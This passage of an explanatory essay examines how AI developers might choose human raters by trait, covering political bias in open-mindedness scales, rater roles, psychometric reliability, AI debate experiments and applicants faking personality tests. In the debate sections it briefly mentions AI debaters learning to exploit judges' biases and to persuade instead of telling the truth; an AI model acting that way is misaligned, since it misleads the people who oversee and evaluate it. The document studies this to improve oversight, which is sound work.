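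*Trust and Contested Beliefs* reports that even the new scale has a correlation of about 0.35 with liberal politics. This could mean that liberals are somewhat more open-minded or that some bias remains. Stanovich and Toplak give evidence that the scale measures more than liberalism. In their sample, liberals scored higher on left-wing authoritarianism, while open-minded people scored lower on both left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism. Liberals were also more likely to believe that Donald Trump's campaign staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him, while open-minded people were less likely to believe it. However, Dolan (2026) points out in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* that the researchers chose all the contested claims to tempt liberals. Testing whether open-minded conservatives resist claims that tempt conservatives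 would require a separate set of claims.

Scores on a scale of open-minded thinking predict performance on nearly every reasoning test that Stanovich and Toplak use, but they don't predict whether people avoid myside bias, the habit of judging arguments more kindly when they support one's own side. Conservatives score lower on the scale but show no more of this bias than liberals. A developer that used the scale to find fair-minded raters for political questions would therefore get a more liberal pool that was no less prone to myside bias. The scale makes more sense for choosing people to check reasoning and evidence.

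It is also unclear that people want raters to be as open-minded as possible. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* says in a footnote that most people would be more rational with more belief flexibility, but that nobody should always maximise it. Many people, religious or not, admire someone who can't be argued out of believing that slavery is wrong. Raters working with a persuasive model will face arguments against convictions of this kind.

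A fairer test might measure what people can do instead of how they describe themselves. *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025) proposes a behavioural measure of open-mindedness and perspective-taking in which people argue for a position they reject and try to pass for one of its supporters. Liberals have to sound like conservatives and vice versa, so neither side can do well just by having the right opinions.

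### What are raters for?

How much public agreement matters depends on which of Coyne's three roles raters have. If their role is to extend the designers' judgment, the developer should select for any trait that makes them agree with the designers, whether or not the public admires it. Coyne sees some merit in this, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to people and keep full responsibility for any harm. But designers often want more than a copy of their own opinions. If they want an accurate model, he argues, they should choose raters who judge accuracy well, even if those raters are nothing like the designers.

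If raters give evidence about facts, the developer should want variety as well as honesty and care, because people in different situations notice different harms. But if raters give evidence about what the community thinks, selecting them for their traits usually distorts that evidence. A pool of unusually empathetic people could exaggerate how many listeners find a song lyric offensive. Coyne makes an exception for people who are unusually good at detecting what others think. He also warns against judging these raters by how well they agree with one another, since their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to know.

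If raters exercise authority for the public, they must be representative and the developer must consent to their decisions. Choosing raters who agree with the designers, coaching them with worked examples and overruling them each destroy the independence their authority depends on. Coyne therefore calls mixing authority and extension "flatly inconsistent".

A mix of authority and evidence is easier to defend. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a verdict both because the jurors were chosen at random and because juries tend to find the truth. The comparison allows for a little selection, since courts dismiss jurors who can't judge a case fairly, and few people think the remaining jurors lose their authority as a result.

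The examples and roles in this table are Coyne's, and the last column applies them to trait selection:

| Question for raters | Role of raters | Select by trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extend the designers' judgment | Yes, for whatever predicts agreement with the designers |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Give evidence about facts | Yes, for honesty and care, as well as expertise |
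| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Give evidence about community standards | Only to exclude people who won't answer honestly or carefully |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Exercise authority | At most, to exclude extremes |

Developers can cause problems by mixing these roles without noticing. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 hiring. The company wanted raters to reproduce its researchers' judgments, but it also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that different groups would find sensitive, which suggests that it wanted evidence it didn't have. Similarly, raters told to pick "harmless" answers may not know whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's.

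### The pluralist objection

Pluralists object to selection even when everyone seems to endorse the trait. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue from the philosophy of science that a varied group of raters makes fewer mistakes. People often notice their blind spots only when someone from a different background disagrees with them. Primatologists, for example, used to explain social hierarchies mainly by what male animals did, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field. A company that chooses raters by character will choose people who seem good to its staff and may turn away people who would have noticed what the staff missed.

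The open-mindedness scale is strong evidence for this. Stanovich and Toplak study bias for a living and had no wish to penalise religious people, but the questions about belief went into the scale in 1999 and nobody in their group saw the problem for twenty years. They say that everyone who wrote those questions was secular, and that they would have noticed sooner if the results had made secular people look bad. An AI company's hiring team is unlikely to be quicker to notice a problem like this.

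Selection also gives the developer power over whose values count, because someone has to pick the traits, write the questions and set the cutoff. Each choice can look harmless, but together they can favor one political side without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer uses five uncorrelated tests, and each score has a correlation of only 0.2 with liberal views. The average of the five scores then has a correlation of 0.2 × √5, or about 0.45, which is stronger than the open-mindedness scale's correlation.

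The developer may even escape blame for the result. Coyne uses the term "responsibility laundering" for when a company says that independent experts or representatives of the public made the decisions, although it kept most of the control itself. Choosing raters by character would be an effective way to do this, because the company never has to overrule anyone.

People can also agree on a trait's name while disagreeing about its meaning, as Religion News Service's *Before we stand on empathy, let's decide what we mean by it* says of PRRI's result. The critics of empathy whom Axios describes don't reject kindness. Their books include *Toxic Empathy: How Progressives Exploit Christian Compassion* and *The Sin of Empathy: Compassion and Its Counterfeits*. Elon Musk thinks empathy is good but people are "weaponizing" it. On abortion, a liberal may expect an empathetic rater to side with the pregnant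 woman, while a conservative may expect the same rater to side with the fetus. Both could vote for empathetic raters, but one of them would then feel cheated by the result.

### Limits that answer the objection

These are good reasons not to let a developer hire the "best" people to decide moral and political questions, but they are weaker against more limited kinds of selection.

One approach is to exclude only extremes, which even pluralists leave room for. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt list malicious raters who reward clearly unethical answers among the problems with RLHF. They also cite the philosopher Heather Douglas, who thinks that a person can reason objectively by taking a balanced position across a range of values, and that this range may exclude extremes such as racist or sexist views. Douglas is describing how individuals think, but a developer could also exclude extremes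 when choosing a pool of raters.

Excluding only extreme scorers on a test hardly changes the politics of the pool. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.35 with liberal views. Hiring the top half of applicants moves the pool's average politics by about 0.28 standard deviations, while rejecting the bottom 2% moves it by less than 0.02. Groups may still pass at different rates, but rejecting so few applicants gives the developer very little influence over the pool's average opinion.

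Filtering raters by their opinions requires someone to decide which views are extreme. This is a serious problem because people in the mainstream rarely think of their own views as extreme. A reader commenting on *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that confident worldviews can be dangerous even when they seem rational and benevolent to the people who hold them, and gives the example of a massacre of 500,000 to 1 million people in 1965–66 that Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The problem is less serious when filtering out sadistic raters, because people of any politics can support doing so.

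Developers could also limit selection to skill, and use it only for factual questions. A liberal and a conservative can both check whether a rater spotted a wrong dose, so neither has to trust the developer's idea of good character. But people also disagree about which questions are factual. Coyne would leave the question about the 2020 election to a representative group, even though there is a fact about who won, because what the model should say about it is a matter of democratic legitimacy.

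Questions of value can then go to representative panels whose members were not selected for virtue. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest borrowing the methods that governments use to choose citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people who together resemble the population. They expect broad input to make more people accept the system. They also suggest letting people affected by an AI system elect their raters or delegate their say to someone they trust. Pluralists could accept this kind of trait selection, since voters would judge character for themselves.

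A panel of this kind is too slow and expensive to compare tens of thousands of answers. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne describes, a representative group instead writes the principles and a model applies them. The group decides only a few important questions, and the developer can choose honest and careful people to check whether the model applied the principles correctly.

The developer still keeps some power, because it must decide how much each panel counts. An answer might satisfy the experts on accuracy but offend most of the public. Coyne admits that his proposal doesn't settle such conflicts, and says developers should also ask whether designers, evidence or the public ought to decide them. A developer that wanted to give up more control could ask a representative panel to approve the trait tests, including the question wording and the cutoff, before any applicant takes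 them.

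## How do social scientists build a valid measure of a trait?

Before a panel can approve a trait test, someone has to write one and show that it works. Psychologists normally start by defining the trait, writing questions and trying them out on volunteers. They then check that the scores are consistent and correlate as expected with other variables. Last, they check whether the scores predict behaviour in people who had no part in building the test.

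Resistance to persuasive but false arguments is a good example. A rater who lacks it will reward a model for misleading people, and probably no political or religious group wants raters who are easily fooled.

### Defining the trait

Psychologists call the quality they want to measure the construct. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that it differs from the indicator, the question or score that stands in for it. If the construct is resistance to misleading arguments, counting how many false arguments a rater rejects can mismeasure it. A rater who knows that there are 538 presidential electors will reject an argument that there are 270, but that takes knowledge rather than resistance. A rater who never changes his mind will reject true arguments as well as false ones.

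A test can separate resistance to false arguments from stubbornness only if it also includes true arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people in the US judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, a language model argued for an answer picked at random. People who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the model argued against it. People who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the model argued for the right one.

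A workable definition of the trait is how often someone is persuaded by sound arguments minus how often they are persuaded by false ones, on subjects they know little about. The average difference in that experiment was 24 percentage points. Someone who never changes their mind scores zero, and so does someone who accepts every argument.

### Questions with known answers

The researcher must know which arguments are false to score such a test. But developers most need good judges for questions that nobody knows the answer to. Irving and Askell proposed a way around this problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

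Irving and Askell's paper is mostly about debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The systems learn whatever wins, which should be telling the truth if the judges are good but may be exploiting their biases if they are bad. Irving and Askell guessed that debate corrects a judge's faults if the judge's ability is above some threshold and magnifies them if it is below. They didn't know which side of the threshold most people are on. In a 2018 talk, Askell described it as a threshold of "rationality and goodness".

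Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to find out whether good judges, or "superjudges", can be identified or trained, as Tetlock's project had identified superforecasters. They proposed testing judges on questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't, so that a judge succeeds by siding with the debater who tells the truth. The false answer has to be plausible, the debaters have to know more than the judge, and the judge needs some facts to check. Cues such as a hesitant voice shouldn't reveal who is lying. Irving and Askell admit that some of these requirements conflict, because a question mustn't be too easy for the judge or too hard for the experimenter to verify.

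Language models couldn't hold a proper debate in 2019, so people debated instead. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, a single pixel from each. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could expose the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy for an honest person and hard for a human liar. Irving and Askell were wary of the result because an AI might be able to invent details that quickly.

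The same method supplies questions for a test of resistance. An applicant judges whether a claim about something obscure is true, reads a short argument for the opposite answer, and then answers again. The argument is false for applicants whose first answer was right and sound for those whose first answer was wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements that would suit a test for hiring raters. The pairs cover ten subjects, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules), and about half of the people in the experiments started with a mistaken view of the subject. However, no experts in these subjects verified the statements. A hiring test would need that check, because a mistake in the answer key penalises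 applicants who know the correct answer.

Researchers next pilot the questions with a few hundred volunteers, some of whom explain their answers aloud. This can reveal questions that people misunderstand, which don't measure the intended trait. In one of Irving and Askell's informal debates, about theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question, and the honest debater never noticed. Researchers also drop questions that nearly everyone gets right, since these don't distinguish between applicants. They closely examine any question on which people with high overall scores do worse than people with low ones, because usually the wording is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

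### Does the test measure one thing?

A person who sees through bad medical arguments may fall for bad legal ones. In that case, "resistance to false arguments" isn't one trait, and a single score for it is misleading. Irving and Askell asked whether a judge's skill in one domain carries over to another. They thought it might, because following an argument is different from knowing the subject, although expertise often doesn't carry over. But they wrote that without evidence of this, nobody could be confident that a good judge would cope with new arguments from a much more capable AI.

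Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden qualities that could explain why answers to different questions go together. In the simplest version, each answer depends on one such quality:

x = λ × f + e

Here x is a person's result on a question, f is the person's level of the trait, λ (the loading) is how strongly the question reflects the trait, and e is everything else that affects the result. With all the variables in standard units, the correlation between two questions should equal the product of their loadings. Two loadings of 0.32, for example, give a correlation of about 0.10. If a medical question correlates with a legal one about as strongly as with another medical one, a single trait is enough to explain the correlations. If the correlations are 0.10 within each subject and zero between subjects, there are two traits. Researchers usually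 look for the structure in one half of the sample and confirm it in the other, because some pattern always appears when there are enough questions.

We can't tell from the recent experiments with human judges which is true of resistance. Rahman and colleagues used only claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues showed each person a single debate. In *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), 192 participants questioned a language model about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, but each person was given only one question on each subject.

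### Reliability and the person near the cut-off

Each score is part trait and part luck. An applicant may guess well, misread a line, or happen to know something about supersonic aircraft. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error of this kind. Researchers can estimate it by giving people the test twice, or from how strongly the questions correlate with one another:

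reliability = k × c / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

k is the number of questions and c is the average correlation between two of them. If c is 0.10, which is plausible for right-or-wrong questions on varied subjects, reliability grows slowly:

| Questions per person | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.70 |
| 81 | 0.90 |

Carro and colleagues' judges are in the first row, Recchia and colleagues' are in the second, and Rahman and colleagues', who completed about nine debates each, are in the third. These teams were testing whether one way of presenting arguments works better than another, so luck hardly matters to their results because it averages out over many people. It matters a great deal when assessing whether a particular person is a good judge.

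Scoring resistance as the difference between two rates makes the score less reliable. Persuadable people give way to both sound and false arguments, so the two rates are correlated, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the stable variation between people. If each rate has a reliability of 0.70 and they correlate at 0.40, the difference has a reliability of (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.50. Raising that to 0.70 takes 2.3 times as many questions, about 98 instead of 42. At two minutes each, that is more than three hours of testing. Better questions are the most efficient remedy. If careful piloting raised c from 0.10 to 0.20, the test would need fewer than half as many questions.

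Reliability also determines how far an individual's score is likely to be from the true one, meaning the average that person would get over endless versions of the test:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

At a reliability of 0.70, a test's standard error is 0.55 times the standard deviation of applicants' scores. If the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, the standard error is 5.5 points. If a developer rejects everyone who scores below 40, an applicant whose true score is 43 will fail 29% of the time, and one whose true score is 38 will pass 36% of the time.

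The developer sees only the test score and has to estimate the true score from it. Low scorers have on average been unlucky, so the best estimate of their true score is closer to the average than their observed score is. For an applicant who scores 39, the estimate is 50 − 0.70 × 11 = 42.3. If scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 70% chance that this applicant's true score is above the cut-off of 40. A developer could give a second version of the test to everyone who scores within a few points of the cut-off. Averaging the two scores raises the reliability to 0.82.

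### Links with other traits

A test can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers therefore predict how strongly its scores should correlate with other measures. Scores on a test of resistance to false arguments, for example, should correlate moderately with reasoning ability, less with vocabulary, and hardly at all with party affiliation. If they correlate closely with vocabulary, the test is mostly measuring vocabulary.

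Random error hides some of these links:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

Suppose resistance has a true correlation of 0.40 with how often a rater rejects misleading answers. The resistance test has a reliability of 0.70, and the measure of each rater's work, based on a handful of comparisons, has a reliability of 0.50. Because both measures are noisy, the observed correlation will be about 0.24. Researchers would need about 135 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 47 if both measures were perfectly reliable. A small study that finds no correlation may therefore have missed a real one because its measures were noisy.

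The formula can also reveal a large overlap between two tests whose observed correlation seems acceptably low. If a new test correlates 0.60 with a vocabulary test, and their reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.80, the true correlation is 0.80, and most of what the new test measures consistently is vocabulary.

Recchia and colleagues come closest to providing real data. Their participants took four reasoning tests after questioning the model. Accuracy on the main task correlated with numeracy at 0.25 and with syllogism scores at 0.15, but not significantly with the other two tests. If the numeracy test had a reliability of 0.70 and the four-question main task had a reliability of 0.31, the true correlation with numeracy would be about 0.54, which would make numeracy a useful sign of a good judge. However, numeracy did not significantly predict the outcomes in any of the team's regression models,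 and correcting for unreliability also magnifies any chance error in the 0.25 correlation.

The experiment's measure of accuracy is a bigger problem. The model's direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions, so anyone who always adopted it would have scored 75%, while participants averaged 71%. A high score could therefore come from deferring to the model, which is nearly the opposite of resistance. Numerate people may have been better at spotting the model's mistakes or quicker to see that they should trust it, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

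Researchers can correct for measurement error to estimate how closely two traits are related, but developers have to hire raters on uncorrected scores. In the earlier formula for the benefit of selection, r is the correlation between scores and the trait, and it can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If reliability is 0.70, r can be at most 0.84, and it is lower to the extent that the test consistently measures something other than the trait.

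### Languages and groups

A question can also mean different things to different people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may rate very consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the problem. The researchers recommend asking raters how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether questions work the same way in different groups.

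To check whether a question is biased, researchers usually compare the answers of people from different groups who have the same overall score. For example, among Americans and Filipinos with the same total, 60% of the Americans and 35% of the Filipinos might see through a false argument about small claims courts. Their scores suggest that they are equally resistant to false arguments, so that question probably depends on knowing American courts. This method requires a few hundred people per group, and it fails if most of the questions share the bias, because then the total is biased too.

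Translating a test can raise or lower everyone's scores. If the Polish version of the test with a cut-off of 40 gives scores 3 points lower, 24% of Polish applicants will fall below the cut-off instead of 16%, though they are no more gullible than anyone else. Before using one cut-off for everyone, researchers have to show that people with the same level of the trait get the same average score in each language. Carro and colleagues recruited only people whose first language was English, and Rahman and colleagues recruited only English speakers in the US. But nearly half of the OpenAI raters who answered the 2022 survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

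Half of the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of them. When the model argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges gave up that answer 61% of the time and sceptics 39%. Mainstream judges accepted sound corrections 78% of the time and sceptics 72%. The sceptics may be better at resisting false arguments, but they may instead distrust advisers more, or these particular arguments may have appealed to mainstream assumptions. The samples are also small, at 76 and 64 sessions. A developer that used these questions to choose raters would favour sceptics without knowing whether it was selecting for resistance to false arguments or for an opinion about the pandemic.

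Irving and Askell warned that any filter for judges would need careful scrutiny for this kind of bias. Filtering directly by opinion wouldn't have helped either. When Rahman and colleagues' judges heard both sides in a debate, the mainstream group ended up right 71% of the time and the sceptics 69%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Predicting ratings in new people

The last step is to give the finished test to people who had no part in its development, let them work as raters, and see whether high scorers reward fewer misleading answers. Skipping this step can make a worthless test look valid. If a team tries 100 worthless questions on 100 raters and keeps the 20 that happen to correlate best with good ratings, the resulting test will correlate with good ratings at about 0.5 in that sample, but at about zero in the next.

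Publishing hypotheses and planned analyses in advance helps stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis works. Recchia and colleagues did this, so they had to report that some of their planned models had failed to run properly.

The rating task in this trial should resemble the real one, including how rare the bad answers are. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* that people who audit AI systems may see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. An applicant who is alert during a test full of false arguments may not stay alert three weeks into the job. But if only 1 answer in 100 is misleading, a rater has to judge 900 answers to see nine misleading ones, and according to the table above, nine may give a reliability of only 0.50. To get a usable measure of each rater, most teams will have to add misleading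 answers, even though this makes the task slightly artificial.

The trial should also check whether the test predicts anything that a work sample of the same length doesn't.

### Has anyone found the superjudges?

Researchers now regularly use Irving and Askell's method with AI systems as the debaters. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% accuracy to 57.6%. They started below 50% because many held mistaken beliefs about the subject. Judges who talked to a single AI adviser that was right half the time didn't improve. Rahman and colleagues found a similar advantage for debate, with accuracy rising from 63% to 70%. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, showing people arguments for both answers didn't change overall accuracy, though it seemed to help in the minority of cases where the model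 was wrong.

These results are about formats, and researchers have made much less progress on telling good judges from bad. Recchia and colleagues tried to reproduce their judges' skill by showing a language model each participant's conversations and telling it to imitate the questioning on new problems. They offered a £6 bonus to any participant whose style raised accuracy by 10 points, but nobody earned it.

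AISI's agenda includes the question of whether developers should give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and credits Irving and Askell for the ideas behind this part. Carro and colleagues' data are somewhat encouraging. Keeping only those made with at least 85% confidence raised the accuracy of judgments from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three quarters of the judgments. Weighting votes by confidence also beat plain majority voting, 65.3% to 62.5%, though the percentages imply a difference of only two group decisions out of 72. Both methods use confidence to select or weight individual judgments. To test whether good calibration is a trait, researchers would need many judgments from each person to see whether the same people are still well calibrated a month later.

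Another approach is to allow for judges' errors instead of looking for good judges. AISI researchers have described a plan to assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, and to design debates that detect when that many errors could change the answer. The system would then report that it is uncertain. Judges could be less reliable under this plan, but somebody would still have to estimate how large the fraction might be, which requires measuring people.

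### How many social scientists does AI safety need?

The title of Irving and Askell's paper became a slogan, but not everyone thinks it is accurate. In the post *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a computational cognitive scientist guesses that only zero to two such jobs open each year. The scientist reads the paper as describing a job for a few people with quantitative doctorates who can program and have run large experiments on humans. The scientist had that background, and suggests that most other social scientists would do more good in policy, operations or community building. According to the post, someone who applied to DeepMind for a job running human experiments was asked early on about neural networks and coding, but not about research on people.

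The guess dates from when Irving worked at DeepMind, and more money is available now. In 2025 AISI's Alignment Fund, which is open to cognitive scientists, awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Irving also co-wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. It calls the cognitive and social properties of human judgments in AI training "strikingly under-examined". *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal with three of the same authors, says that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how companies develop frontier AI. One of its four main questions is what human feedback actually measures.

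Both views can be right. Few companies hire for this work, and most of it hasn't been done. A small team with the right training can build one good test with perhaps a thousand paid participants, even if permanent jobs are scarce.

### What machine-learning teams tend to miss

Ghafouri and colleagues think AI researchers have their priorities backwards, because they keep improving the algorithms that process ratings but seldom ask whether the ratings contain real preferences. A team with the same priorities may set a cut-off score without checking how many applicants would fall on the other side of it if they were retested a week later. It may also treat agreement among raters as proof that a measure is valid, although raters can agree because they share a misunderstanding.

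Researchers still need to pilot a test on humans, even though they can now develop it on simulated people by having a language model answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographics and pandemic beliefs of their human judges and had it judge the same debates. It reached the same verdict as the human 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and did no better than GPT-4o without those details. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates that helped people often didn't help AI judges, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. Newer models may imitate people better, but a question that separates gullible people from careful ones won't necessarily separate imitations of them, and researchers can only find out whether it does by running the human pilot.

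### What social scientists can't settle alone

The arguments are the hardest part of this test, and psychologists can't supply them. Irving and Askell wanted to know how judges perform against debaters who argue well, since a trained AI will search for whatever persuades its judges. Carro and colleagues' debaters weren't trained to win debates, so someone who sees through them may still fall for a model that has practised on thousands of people. Machine-learning researchers would have to produce stronger arguments as models improve, and each new version of the test would have to keep some old questions so that scores from different years can be compared.

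Questions with known answers also test only half of Askell's threshold, a judge's rationality but not their goodness. Irving and Askell suggest a partial solution based on an experiment in which employers responded differently to identical résumés with white-sounding and Black-sounding names. Nobody knows which candidate deserved the job, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so a test can catch a judge whose verdict changes with it. For some other questions, they say it may be best to admit that people can't answer them reliably and to stop AI systems from presenting their answers as reliable.

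Expertise in measurement is also not enough to decide which traits raters should have. Voudouris and colleagues list "plural and contested values" among the five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Even for resistance to false arguments, which hardly anyone opposes, someone has to choose the cut-off. A psychologist can report how many applicants a cut-off will turn away by mistake, but whether keeping out people who are easier to fool justifies those mistakes depends on how much harm a fooled rater can do and how much a rejected applicant loses.

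## Can a trait be measured in people who want the job?

Most personality questionnaires ask people to describe themselves. Someone who enjoys cruelty may admit it in an anonymous survey, where the answer has no consequences for them, but the same person applying for a job will see at once which answer the employer wants. Faking, or answering to look suitable rather than truthfully, can make a questionnaire useless for choosing applicants even if it is reliable and valid among volunteers.

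### How much do applicants fake?

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. The pattern differed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants adjust their answers to the job.

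Some of the gap between applicants' and non-applicants' scores could be real, since conscientious people may apply for more jobs. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) avoids this problem by combining 20 studies that tested the same people twice, once as applicants and once when little depended on the result. People still described themselves moderately more favorably as applicants. By conservative estimates, 30–50% of applicants fake their answers.

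People fake by different amounts, which changes how they rank, so a developer can't correct for faking just by moving the cut-off. That would work if everyone faked by the same amount. A conscientiousness cut-off that rejects 10% of volunteers would reject only about 4% of applicants if they all scored 0.45 standard deviations higher, and raising it would restore the 10%. But suppose 30% of applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation and the rest answer honestly. If the developer hires the top 10%, about 70% of its hires will be fakers. If it only rejects the bottom 10%, fakers will make up 33% of those who remain, slightly more than the original 30%. Faking therefore does more damage when a developer hires the highest scorers than when it excludes the lowest.

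Some psychologists think faking matters little, because personality tests still predict job performance among applicants. That may be good enough for a sales job, which involves working out what people want to hear. It is less reassuring for a test of malevolence, since a manipulative applicant is especially likely to use that skill to fake the answers.

People with strong dark traits tend to conceal them, according to *What is malevolence?*, and recent evidence suggests that they have at least partial insight into those traits. In one study, even people with relatively high levels of dark traits rated such traits as more unlikeable than likeable, so they have some idea of what to hide. Narcissists are a partial exception, because many sincerely believe their inflated account of themselves. A narcissist who claims to be unusually caring may not be faking, in which case a warning to answer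 honestly wouldn't help.

Faking also weakens tests used only to exclude people. In the earlier example, a test catches 16 of the 20 dangerous people among 1,000 applicants and wrongly rejects 49 others. If half of the dangerous people fake well enough to look ordinary, the test catches eight or nine of them and still rejects the same 49.

### Is a noisy test better than none?

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about measuring malevolence, Jamie Harris says he thinks noisy, imperfect screening is probably better than none. He points out that governments already use security clearances and that US agencies use lie detectors despite their unreliability. He also expects easy progress because few people work on the problem, and suggests trying new tests on organisations linked to effective altruism. He presents this as a first attempt to make the case, not a balanced assessment.

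William McAuliffe, a psychologist whose doctoral research was about this problem, replied that he had started out hopeful and become much more pessimistic. He wrote that measures that are harder to fake are also much noisier, so fakeable measures tend to predict individuals' behaviour better, despite their biases. He also denied that the field is neglected, saying that several branches of psychology have worked on faking for years.

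McAuliffe cited one of his own studies as a failed attempt. *Searching for Prosociality in Qualitative Data* (2020) tried to predict who gives to charity from people's descriptions of their personal goals, which weren't requested as a test of kindness. A machine-learning program predicted donations well among the 984 people it was trained on, but virtually nothing it had learned worked on another 496. Human readers couldn't predict donations from the descriptions either. The descriptions were probably too short, and McAuliffe thinks getting a stronger signal could require something as invasive as collecting, without permission, everything a person has written online.

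Clare Diane Harris, another commenter, agreed with him about questionnaires, which she called "(worse than) useless" for screening, though still valuable in anonymous research. But she thinks objective measures deserve more study. She argued that even an expensive test that is hard to scale could be used for a few very powerful positions, and that organisations filling such positions hardly ever use objective tests.

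Jamie Harris is right if a test's errors are random, because even a weak correlation with the trait makes selection slightly better than chance, but not if the worst applicants fake the most. Suppose each standard deviation of manipulativeness lowers an applicant's honest score by 0.6 points but adds 0.8 points through extra faking. More manipulative people then get better scores, and a developer would do better to hire at random. Nobody in the exchange showed that real applicants fake this unequally.

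Whether McAuliffe or Clare Harris is right depends on how much applicants fake their answers. Suppose honest answers to a questionnaire correlate 0.7 with a trait, and a test that nobody can fake correlates 0.45 with it. The questionnaire is then the better measure only if applicants' actual answers correlate more than about 0.64 with their honest ones. McAuliffe is probably right about traits that most applicants exaggerate only a little. Clare Harris has the stronger case on sadism, because the few people a developer wants to catch have the most to hide.

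### Making applicants choose between statements

A forced-choice questionnaire makes people rank statements instead of agreeing or disagreeing with each one. If the statements are equally attractive, an applicant can't claim all of them. In one set of three, people rank "I am a loner", "I dislike myself" and a statement about having no interest in other people's problems.

Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020), in *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, tested this on 1,867 people in Germany. Each person filled in a personality questionnaire honestly and then again as if applying for a master's degree in psychology, with a description of the ideal candidate. One group rated single statements, another ranked sets of statements matched for desirability, and a third ranked a mix of well and poorly matched sets. On conscientiousness, faking raised scores by 1.62 standard deviations with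 ratings, 0.47 with matched sets and 0.63 with the mix.

The faked answers had little to do with the honest ones in any format, so this is a less clear success for matched sets than it looks. The correlation between people's honest and faked scores was 0.13 to 0.36 with matched sets and 0.19 to 0.31 with ratings. Wetzel and colleagues also checked whether scores predicted things such as people's health and social activities. Where experts had expected a link, the average correlation was 0.19 to 0.26 with honest answers and about 0.10 with faked ones, in every format. Links the experts had not expected also averaged about 0.10, so faking seems to have removed nearly all the useful information.

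Forced choice limits how far people can inflate their scores, which matters if a developer compares applicants with a fixed cut-off. It doesn't necessarily help rank applicants correctly, and earlier research on this is mixed. In one experiment that Wetzel and colleagues describe, faked forced-choice scores still correlated moderately with supervisors' ratings of performance, while faked self-ratings didn't correlate with them at all. In another, forced choice preserved people's order no better than self-ratings did. All these participants were told to fake, and real applicants usually fake less.

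The results for dark traits are worse. Valone and Meade (2024), in *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*, wrote new questionnaires in both formats and asked people to respond like an ideal job applicant. The forced-choice version did not reduce faking. One likely reason is that it is hard to find statements that look as bad as an admission of cruelty, and most applicants would rather call themselves disorganised than cruel.

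### Implicit tests and laboratory tasks

Other tests avoid asking people about themselves. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Someone who associates planes with speed should sort faster when "planes" and "fast" share a key than when "planes" and "slow" do. Psychologists have used the test to study racial prejudice, self-esteem and suicidal tendencies.

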